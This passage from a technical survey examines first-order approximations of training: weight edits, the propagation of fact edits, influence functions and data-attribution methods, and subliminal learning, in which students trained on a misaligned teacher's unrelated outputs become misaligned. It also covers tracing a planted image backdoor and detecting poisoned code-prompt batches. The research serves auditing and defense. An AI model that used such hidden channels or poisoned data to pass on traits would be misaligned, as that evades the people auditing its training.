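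Unwanted behaviors also fit the definition of disentanglement less well than image tasks. Photographs of cars and pictures of digits are separate sets of inputs, but flattery or deception can appear in a conversation about anything. If unwanted and useful behaviors share inputs, the edit cannot be confined to a separate region of inputs. Some weight edits have failed to remove broad misalignment from language models. A successful subtraction is good evidence that the model will do worse on inputs like those tested, but weak evidence that it has lost the ability.

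One tool from this work could help an overseer choose what to test. The squared length of ∇f(x; w₀)·τ, taken over all the model's outputs, estimates how strongly a task vector will affect an input x. Porrello and colleagues found that, with the penalty, this value was close to zero for inputs from other tasks and clearly higher for inputs from the vector's own task. Without the penalty, the two groups were harder to tell apart. Before making an edit, a developer could compute this value on a broad sample of inputs and look first at those that have high values but are unrelated to the vector's task.

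### Editing a single fact

Developers also use small weight changes to correct individual facts in a language model. Such an edit should carry over to what follows from the fact. If an edit changes a company's location from Lyon to Paris, the model should stop treating "the company is not in Paris" as true, and its answers about where the company's employees work should change too. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) examines what it calls the linear propagation assumption, the idea that small, first-order updates carry over in this way automatically.

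They first checked whether a first-order calculation predicts the effect of an edit on the fact itself. For each of 100 facts, they computed the gradient g of the correct answer's score in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with respect to the weights in layer 10. They then moved those weights a distance η along the gradient, which gives a predicted change in the score of η‖g‖. The table compares the actual changes with the predicted ones across the facts. A slope of 1 means the actual changes matched the predictions on average, and R² is the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions explain.

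| Step size η | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The prediction holds for step sizes up to 0.01, where it overstates the change by about a tenth, but it is nearly useless at 0.1. These steps are distances in the weights of one layer, so they aren't directly comparable to the step sizes used in fine-tuning. The result supports local linearity, the weakest of the three claims about linear training, for the edited fact's score. It doesn't test whether the fact's consequences change correctly.

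For a negation to change correctly under every small update, its score must fall by as much as the original statement's score rises. This requires the two gradients to point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Chang and colleagues compared 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", scoring the answer "Paris" after both. The average cosine was 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, 0.86 for Qwen3-30B and 0.62 for Olmo-3-7B. With a cosine of 0.85 and gradients of equal length, an update along the gradient for the "is" prompt that raises the score of "Paris" by 1 after "is" also raises it by 0.85 after "is not".

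Part of this similarity probably has little to do with logic. Chang and colleagues used the weights of the last transformer block and the output matrix, where raising the score of the same word after two similar texts requires similar changes. The measurement still shows that following the gradient for one prompt is a bad way to edit the model's response to the other.

One better direction is the difference between the two gradients, which raises the first score and lowers the second by equal amounts. At a cosine of 0.85, the weights have to move about 3.7 times as far to raise the first score by 1 as they would along the first gradient alone, which makes it harder to stay within the range where the first-order prediction holds. The developer also has to know in advance which consequences to include. Chang and colleagues want the consequences to follow for every update direction because a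 model stores so many overlapping facts that finding a safe direction for each edit may be impractical.

They prove that gradients could in principle have the right structure for negations and for reversed relations such as "parent of" and "child of", but argue that gradients can't have the right structure for two-step consequences. For example, "Ana works for a company based in Paris" follows from a fact about Ana and a fact about her company, so the argument concerns statements of the form "p and q".

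Let u be the gradient for p, so that the gradient for "not p" is −u. Suppose a fixed rule B combines the gradients of two statements into the gradient of their conjunction. Chang and colleagues assume that if a weighted sum of gradients is zero, it must still be zero after each statement is joined with q. This makes B linear in each input. Since "p and p" means the same as p, B(u, u) = u. Likewise, "not p and not p" means the same as "not p", so B(−u, −u) = −u. But linearity in both inputs makes the two minus signs cancel, so B(−u, −u) = B(u, u) = u. Then u = −u, so u must be zero, which means that no small update can change the model's belief in p.

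The proof is correct, but the assumption about linear combinations is too strong. Suppose a model's scores are probabilities that obey the usual rules at all nearby weights. The probabilities of "p and q" and "not p and q" then add up to the probability of q, so their gradients add up to the gradient for q. The gradients for p and "not p" cancel, so under the assumption the gradients for the two conjunctions would cancel too, making the gradient for q zero. A perfectly consistent model therefore violates the assumption whenever the gradient for q is not zero, even though its small updates carry over correctly to every conjunction.

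The theorem excludes only one kind of rule for combining gradients, so edits might still reach two-step consequences. Chang and colleagues say that propagation remains possible when their conditions fail, but that first-order geometry alone cannot guarantee it for every update. The measured gradients give stronger reason to doubt that edits propagate, as do earlier tests that Chang and colleagues cite, in which edited models failed to update negations and implications. Before making a small edit, a developer can predict how each consequence's score will change by multiplying the planned weight change by that score's gradient, but only for consequences that someone has thought to list.

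## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Training examples change a model's weights, as edits do, so a similar first-order calculation can estimate how much each example contributed to an answer. If a model gives a false or dangerous answer, an investigator could use these estimates to look for the examples responsible. An example may count as responsible because retraining the model without it would change the answer, or because it pushed the model toward that answer at some point during training. Different examples may meet these two criteria, and the finished model may treat still others as most similar to the question.

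### The influence function

Let J(w) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has found weights w* that minimize it. Now reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes J(w) − εL_z(w), where L_z is the loss on z. Setting ε = 1/N removes the example completely. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(w) − ε∇L_z(w) = 0.

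Differentiating this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dw/dε) = ∇L_z(w*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Solving for dw/dε and multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query q gives the influence function. Removing z changes the loss on q by approximately

(1/N) ∇L_q(w*)·H⁻¹∇L_z(w*).

The gradient on z gives the direction in which z moved the weights, and the gradient on q gives the effect on q of moving them. The inverse curvature matrix H⁻¹ between the two gradients accounts for the other training examples, whose loss rises steeply when the weights move in some directions and barely rises in others.

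Statisticians developed the method decades ago, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. The derivation assumes that training has converged, that the loss has a single minimum with an invertible H, and that the change in weighting is small. Deep networks usually violate the first two assumptions because developers often stop training early, H typically has zero or negative eigenvalues, and the minimum a network approaches depends on its initial weights. The third is reasonable for reweighting one example among millions but not a tenth of the dataset. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the original formula performs poorly in practice.

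The usual repair replaces H with G + λI. For squared loss and a single output, G is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples, and the constant λ, called damping, makes the matrix invertible. This version contains only first derivatives of the network's output, so it is a calculation in the linearized model around the final weights. One can rewrite it with the tangent kernel at those weights. Removing example i changes the output on x by approximately

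−[K(x, X)(K + NλI)⁻¹]ᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where X stands for the training inputs and K for the kernel matrix between them. The last factor is the error that remains on the example at the end of training.

### Two different questions about removal

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the repaired formula answers a different question from the one people usually ask. For squared loss, it approximates the weights that minimize

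(1/N) Σᵢ ½(f(xᵢ; w) − f(xᵢ; wₛ))² − (1/N) L_z(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wₛ‖²,

where wₛ are the weights at which training actually stopped. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to its current ones, even where those are wrong. The second removes the pull of z, and the third keeps the weights near wₛ. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence, which replaces the squared difference for other losses. "Local response" is a simpler name for it.

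*Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the repaired formula the exact influence for this new objective. That is correct for an infinitesimal change in weighting, because the first term's curvature at wₛ is exactly G. For complete removal, the formula is still an approximation, even to the local response.

A small linear model shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Suppose it trains by gradient flow on 100 examples, starting from zero weights, and every target is 1. Some examples each have a feature that no other example shares, so no other example affects the output on them. Training stops when the output reaches 0.8 on such an example with an input of size 1. The table shows how much the output on an example changes when that example is removed from the training set, with λ = 0.1. Retraining starts from zero weights and lasts as long as the original run, with the same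 step for each remaining example.

| Removed example | Output before removal | Change after retraining | Local response | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a feature to itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| One of two identical copies | 0.96 | −0.16 | −0.0036 | −0.0033 |
| Has a feature to itself, input twice as large | 0.998 | −0.998 | −0.0006 | −0.0005 |

The influence function is close to the local response, but both are at least 40 times smaller than the effect of retraining. The ranking by influence is also wrong. The example in the last row has the largest effect under retraining, because without it the model would never have learned that feature, but it has the lowest influence. The model has fitted it almost perfectly, so hardly any error is left to produce a gradient. If training had continued to convergence, all three influences would be zero. Nonlinearity can't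 be the cause of these discrepancies, because the model is exactly linear.

To find out what causes the discrepancy in real networks, Bae and colleagues split it into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence function starts from the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the weights near their current values.
3. Retraining without an example also continues to fit all the others, if training had not converged.
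4. The formula linearizes the response.
5. Computing the inverse curvature matrix introduces numerical error.

The first three were the largest in all the experiments with neural networks, which included image classifiers and a small transformer trained on text. The linearization error shrank as networks became wider and grew sharply as more examples were removed.

They also deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the measured change. The table gives the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

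| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Local response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, correlations of around 0.4 can easily arise by chance, so the first two columns show no reliable relationship. The last column is strong evidence for the reinterpretation, though a few large values may account for some of these correlations. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the local response was only 0.52.

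Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are still useful, since many applications don't depend on the result of retraining. One such application is finding mislabeled examples. A mislabeled example often conflicts with the rest of the data, so the model's error on it stays large, and so does its gradient. But the local response is weak evidence that a model would not have given a harmful answer without a certain document.

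### Explanations from a kernel surrogate

Researchers can also use the tangent kernel at the end of training to explain an output through similar training examples. Vyas and colleagues showed only that this kernel matches the accuracy of trained image classifiers. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a kernel model also reproduces a network's confidence in each answer.

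Their surrogate gives class c the score

Σᵢ W_{c,i} κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c,

where κ is a version of the tangent kernel, and the weights W and offsets b come from fitting the surrogate to the network's training data. Each term in the sum is one training example's contribution, with the offset divided equally among the examples. To compute κ, they add up the kernel values over the network's outputs and normalize the result, so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

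Engel and colleagues compared how the surrogate and the network rank test inputs by confidence in the correct class. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.776, so the two put about 89% of image pairs in the same order. It was 0.78 for BERT-base, a small language model, on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Across the networks, the average was between 0.70 and 0.88. The surrogates are therefore good rough models of the networks' confidence.

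They did not compare the contributions with the results of retraining, but they did test whether the kernel could trace an attack. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class, so that the trained network gave this label to any image with the square. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had been tampered with. This caught every test image with the square, and 99.99% of the flagged images had one.

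This success is weak evidence that the surrogate is faithful to the network. Without normalization, the kernel traced the attack almost as well, even though its surrogate's rank correlation with the network on the altered images was only 0.125. Tracing the attack requires only that images altered with the yellow square have similar gradients.

The contributions also cast doubt on explaining a prediction with a short list of examples. Engel and colleagues never found a classification dominated by a few examples. Most of the total came from small contributions spread over the whole training set, and they warn that showing only the top examples can mislead. They attribute this spread to their normalization, so it is partly a property of the method and may not reflect how the network decides.

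A surrogate can match every prediction and still assign the wrong value to individual examples. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) concerns a measure that averages how much an example improves performance when added to different subsets of the training data. Computing this directly would require fine-tuning the model on many subsets, so some researchers instead use regression with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. Shin and colleagues prove that two kernels can give the same predictions after training on the full dataset but assign different values to its examples. The values also depend on performance after training on subsets, which agreement on the full dataset does not test.

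### Regression on projected gradients

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023 to estimate the effect of removing examples from large datasets. It linearizes the network around its final weights. For a classifier, this turns training into logistic regression with the gradients as features. A random projection compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers, which approximately preserves the tangent kernel. If g is the compressed gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, the score of training example i for a query x is

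g(x)·(Σⱼ g(xⱼ)g(xⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(xᵢ) (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example i. TRAK averages the results over several trained models. The score has the same structure as the repaired influence function, including a final factor that vanishes for examples the model has fitted perfectly.

The standard test for attribution scores is the linear datamodeling score. A researcher retrains the model without each of many random subsets of the training data, then computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in a query's loss. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

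*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested TRAK and a standard influence function in this way. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the images removed, these methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model fine-tuned with LoRA to follow instructions, they did no better than guessing. The tests held all the randomness of training fixed, including the order of the examples. That makes the task harder than predicting the average over many random runs, which TRAK was designed to do, and partly explains the low scores.

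### A cheaper calculation for linearizable models

If a model is nearly linear in its weights, the influence function can predict retraining well. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, developed a version for this case. They train with a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², which gives the linearized model a single best solution. Removing data then changes the weights by a combination of the training gradients,

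Δw = Σᵢ aᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w₀),

so it is enough to find one coefficient aᵢ for each example and output. The coefficients of the removed examples follow directly from the errors that the trained model makes on them. The others come from a system of linear equations whose size depends on the number of remaining examples, however many weights the model has. Removing more data makes the system smaller. The calculation requires the full kernel matrix, which limits it to small datasets.

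They compared the estimates with retrained models, measuring accuracy on the removed data and the distance between the two sets of weights. For linearized networks trained on 2,000 images, the estimates stayed close to the retrained models even when they removed a large share of the data. When they used the infinite-width kernel and removed half the training set, the estimated changes in outputs and loss were accurate on ten test images.

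When the penalty λ was strong, an ordinary fully connected network followed its linearized model and the estimates matched retraining. When it was weak, the weights moved further, and both the new version and the standard influence function became unreliable. The stronger penalty also lowered test accuracy, a trade-off that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also found when fine-tuning RoBERTa. Sun and Valaee suggest that the method may work for fine-tuned models whose weights stay close to the pretrained ones, but small weight changes alone do not guarantee that a model is nearly linear.

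### A controlled test on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining a model many times is infeasible at that scale, so researchers often read the top-ranked examples and judge whether they look relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked relevance more rigorously in *Under the Influence* (2026), using models small enough to train twice.

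They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and used automatic filters to find every training sentence that contained it. They then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If the first model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect variant and the second did not, the removed sentences presumably caused the difference between the models. An influence function should then rank those sentences near the top.

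The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical properties were:

- quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars");
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself");
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?");
- negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that normally need a negation.

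The researchers also tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained an additional model on Wikipedia for this purpose.

Filtering worked well for grammar. In the largest model, accuracy on negative polarity items fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on questions fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. The full model was hardly better than chance on questions, so some of the pairs may have passed the check by luck. Two models guessing independently would produce the required pattern on a quarter of the pairs.

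Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, which left 52 usable facts for the main corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. Removing the sentences for one fact sometimes helped the model with another. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

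The three influence methods differ in how they handle the inverse curvature matrix. GradSim leaves it out and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates it from correlations between compressed gradients. K-FAC approximates it with two small matrices per layer, as Porrello and colleagues' penalty does. All three methods normalized the gradients so that a few very large ones would not dominate.

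For each query, the researchers ranked the training sentences by how much more they supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the top ten that had the target property, for the best of the three methods in the largest models. The last column compares this with BM25, a standard search method that matches words and uses no gradients.

| Property | Share of the top ten | BM25 |
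|---|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers | up to 86% | lower |
| Questions and negative polarity items | up to 51% | about equal for questions, lower for polarity items |
| Reflexive pronouns | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

On average, sentences with the target property scored higher than the rest in most combinations of property, method and model size. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, so the curvature matrix helps. But the top few examples were often mostly sentences without the property, and for reflexive pronouns a plain word search was far better. BM25 was at a disadvantage on facts because two statements that differ only in the answer give it little to match except the answer's name. It did much better when it ranked sentences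 by their match with the correct statement alone.

Many of the other top sentences had some connection to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" can support "The boy hurt himself" because both link a pronoun to the boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to the normalization, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

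The ranking also required a correct sentence and a matched incorrect one. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for three of the five kinds of property, but not for reflexive pronouns or negative polarity items. An investigator looking at a strange output outside a controlled experiment may have no such pair.

This experiment tests whether the top sentences contain the property, but the researchers did not retrain without them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did retrain, using transformers with 67 million parameters and testing 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained a new model without them. For all 15 phenomena and with five different initializations, accuracy fell more than when they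 removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

A top-ranked sentence without the target property can therefore still have helped the model learn that property. This result concerns groups of 60,000 sentences, so it gives little reason to trust the rank of any single sentence. It does show that the local response can help predict the effects of retraining, at least by identifying groups that matter more than random ones.

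### Adding up the training run

All the methods so far start from a single set of weights, usually the final ones. One can instead add up what each example did at every step. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors, the final output is exactly

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) dt,

where the integral runs over the whole of training. This is the path claim from the start. Domingos used the identity in 2020 to argue that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, a model that predicts from weighted similarities to its training examples. His "path kernel" is the integral of the tangent kernel over the run, and the coefficient of example i is

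aᵢ(x) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one coefficient, which is the same for every query x. Here the coefficient depends on x, so each new query requires going through the training run again. The coefficient can also be undefined. If the kernel value is 1 while the error is 1, and then −1 for an equally long time while the error is 0.5, the kernel values cancel and the denominator is zero, even though the example changed the output. The identity correctly describes the training run, but calling the result a kernel machine suggests a simpler model than it provides.

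The record does not predict what would happen if an example were removed, either. In the linear model above, each of the two identical copies contributes 0.48 to their shared output of 0.96. Removing one lowers the output by only 0.16, because the remaining copy has more error to correct and so contributes more.

### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by calculating how a small change in an example's weight would affect the rest of the run. Their method, MAGIC, starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how the examples in that batch affected the next set of weights, then passes the gradient back to the weights before the step. For plain gradient descent, reducing the weight of example i by a small amount ε changes the query's loss by approximately

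ε Σₜ ηₜ Δₜ₊₁·∇Lᵢ(wₜ),

where the sum covers the steps that used the example, ηₜ is the step size, and Δₜ₊₁ is the gradient of the final loss on the query with respect to the weights just after step t. The path identity uses the query's gradient at the moment of the step. Δₜ₊₁ also includes everything that later training would do to amplify or undo the change.

This calculation does not need a fixed kernel, convergence or an inverse curvature matrix. With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, while existing methods scored about 0.25 and zero, respectively. It also predicted the size of the change in loss. Of the methods discussed here, MAGIC's predictions matched the results of retraining best by far.

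However, the method is still a first-order approximation, in the weights of the training examples rather than those of the network. Its scores fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. The linear model shows that the approximation can fail even for a single example.

| Removed example | Drop after retraining | Contribution along the path | Drop predicted by differentiating through training |
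|---|---|---|---|
| Has a feature to itself | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| One of two identical copies | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.064 |
| Has a feature to itself, input twice as large | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

The prediction is almost exact for a 1% reduction in an example's weight. In the last row, though, the model fits the example so quickly that a slightly lower weight hardly matters, while removing the example erases what the model learned from it. Tests that remove random examples may miss this failure because they rarely remove the only source of something. An investigator faces this case when asking whether a model memorized a secret from one document.

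The calculation requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights do not cause erratic changes in the result. Achieving this often means modifying standard training recipes. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, the calculation works on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Each query takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model.

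Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for large sets of queries. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so they choose a few informative sums and use them to estimate the influences on each query. Their methods outperform the alternatives on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. The estimate for each query can only combine the results of those few passes, so it could miss the examples behind a rare behavior that has little in common with the other queries.

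### When an example has its effect

The same example can affect an output differently at different stages of training. In the three-weight network introduced at the start, a training step on the input e₁ changes the output on e₁ at a rate equal to the kernel value times the remaining error. With a = 0.1 initially, that rate starts at 0.01. It rises to about 0.5 when the output is halfway to its target, because the kernel has grown a hundredfold, and then falls to zero as the error disappears. An influence function calculated at the end of training would assign zero influence to this example, even though everything the network learned came from it.

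Larger networks, such as the modular addition networks of Mohamadi and colleagues, also have kernels that change during training, so the order of the data can matter. Sindlinger and colleagues leave to future work whether their methods find examples from early in training as reliably as later ones.

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes the weights that the pretraining examples helped produce. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, therefore compute the gradient for a pretraining example at the pretrained weights and the gradient for the query at the fine-tuned weights. They connect the two through the inverse curvature matrices of both stages. On their test of tracing facts to pretraining data, this worked better than computing everything at the fine-tuned weights, which is indirect evidence that an example's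 influence differs between the two stages.

The formula's derivation assumes that fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, although the actual run may have had none. The justification is a further assumption that the weights stay close to their pretrained values. The formula may therefore be unreliable after long supervised fine-tuning, which the public models examined by Nguyen and colleagues had undergone.

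### Choosing a method for an audit

Some audits need only the local response. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding batches of prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. The method estimates how far the model's weights would shift to accommodate each response, and flags batches whose shifts differ from those of harmless prompts. In the best cases, a contaminated batch scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time. The estimate ignores retraining, but this does not matter because the method is not meant to explain how the model learned to write insecure code. Gradient scores for filtering unsafe fine-tuning data also estimate the effect of further training from a given set of weights.

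Other audit questions call for different methods.

| Question | Method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which training examples should a person read first? | Influence function together with a word search | Examples that the model has fitted perfectly get low scores |
| Does this input resemble known poisoned data? | Similarity under the final tangent kernel | Similar gradients do not show what caused the behavior |
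| Which examples moved this output during training? | Sum along the training path | Redundant examples get credit although others could replace them |
| How would this run have ended without a small part of the data? | Differentiating through training | The prediction can fail for a memorized example or a large group |
| Would newly trained models still behave this way without the data? | Retraining with several random seeds | Expensive, and often impossible for the largest models |

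The last question is the relevant one when a developer claims to have made a model safe by removing certain documents from its training data. An influence score can help choose the documents, but supporting the claim requires retraining at least one model without those documents, even if it is a smaller model.

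## Subliminal learning: a one-step theorem and full training runs

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behavior from training data that look unrelated to that behavior, so an investigator who traces it to those examples will see nothing wrong with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026. They also proved a theorem about a single training step, so the later experiments test how far such a result holds over a full training run.

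In the main experiment, researchers gave a language model (the teacher) a system prompt, or standing instruction, to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything else. They trained a second copy of the same model (the student) on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. Afterwards, the student named the owl as its favorite animal much more often than before. Students trained on numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned.

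### Rates and controls

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the number experiment with open models. Qwen2.5-7B named the owl in 1.1% of its answers before training and in 30.7% after training on numbers from a copy of itself that preferred owls. For whales the rate rose from 0.6% to 48.1%, but for cats only from 1.7% to 6.5%. Repeat runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for owls and 30 for whales. Llama-3.1-8B acquired the owl preference in some runs but none of the four other preferences.

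They then trained each student on numbers generated by other models. To make transfer more likely, they used the untrained student to score 40,000 lists by how much more likely the biased system prompt made each one, and kept the top 10,000. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the owl or, in a separate experiment with a malicious teacher, were misaligned.

| Model that wrote the numbers | Owl: Qwen student | Owl: Llama student | Owl: Gemma student | Misaligned: Qwen student | Misaligned: Llama student | Misaligned: Gemma student |
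|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 45.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

Each student changed most when trained on data written by its own model. Llama's misalignment rates are uninformative because it hardly changed even when trained on its own numbers.

Subliminal learning is weaker when the student and teacher start from different models, but it doesn't always disappear. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. Qwen students trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%.

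Cloud and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with small image classifiers, whose starting weights are easier to control. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to read handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

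In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) used the same design with teachers that started from different random weights than the students, and the students' accuracy stayed at chance. When the teacher and students started from the same weights and the teacher was trained on scrambled digit labels, the students learned the scrambled labels.

### The one-step theorem

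Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and w₀ + d the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. List the model's outputs on all the shared inputs in one vector, and let J be the matrix of their gradients at w₀, with one row for each output. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by approximately Jd. The student starts at w₀ and minimizes half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, so its first gradient step is

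Δw = η JᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d·Δw = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖².

This is a squared length multiplied by a positive step size, so it is never negative. It is zero only if Jd = 0, meaning the teacher's change had no first-order effect on any output on the shared data. Otherwise the student's first step goes partly in the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the data are about.

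The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and its errors include every difference between the two models, so the inner product with d can have either sign.

A student can also move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring the trait. Suppose a model has two weights, the shared data depend only on the first, and the trait's strength is −w₁ + 2w₂. A teacher that raises both weights by 1 strengthens its trait by 1. The student learns only the change in w₁, which weakens its trait by 1. This can't happen if the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss, because d then points along the negative gradient of that loss and the student's first step can't raise the loss to first order. After a longer run, d need not point in that direction, so the student's first step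 can raise the loss.

The theorem doesn't cover the owl experiment because the teacher there has a system prompt and unchanged weights, so d is zero. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer from fine-tuned teachers, and the theorem can apply to those.

### How large the effect is

A positive inner product can be tiny, and the theorem's quantity, ‖Jd‖², is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Madl trained students in the digit experiment on 54 kinds of noise. With d scaled to length 1, ‖Jd‖² had a rank correlation of −0.10 with the students' accuracy. The cosine between the first step and d, which depends only on direction, had a correlation of 0.95. The cosines were small. For one kind of noise, a cosine of 0.056 gave a predicted accuracy of 81.5%, and the students then reached 82.5%.

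The linearization becomes less accurate as the teacher moves farther. The cosine between the network's actual first step and JᵀJd fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as that distance grew, so Madl trusts the prediction most for teachers that have been fine-tuned only briefly.

In language models, Liu and colleagues compared the first-order prediction for single examples with the change that one training step produced along a trait direction. The two agreed closely, as local linearity implies. They also scored each example by how much more likely the biased system prompt made it. This score barely predicted the effect of one step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Over 200 steps, it predicted the drift of ten student runs much better, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that improvement comes from averaging, because each run used a group of examples with similar scores.

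### Whether it lasts

After the first step the student is no longer at w₀, so the theorem doesn't apply to its later gradients. At each step of the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of its error on real digits. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. Two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.002, so the alignment is weak but larger than expected by chance.

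To test whether this small alignment mattered, they removed the part of each update that lay along the digit gradient whenever it would have helped with digits. Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that a small first-order effect, repeated over the run, causes the transfer. Removing the component on every step would be a cleaner test, because this intervention left in place the updates that made the student worse at digits.

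Weakening the alignment for part of the run had a much smaller effect. Kitkana and Arora tried a published defense, liminal training, which penalizes changes in the student's outputs early on and then relaxes the penalty. The student learned digits more slowly at first but still reached 49% accuracy.

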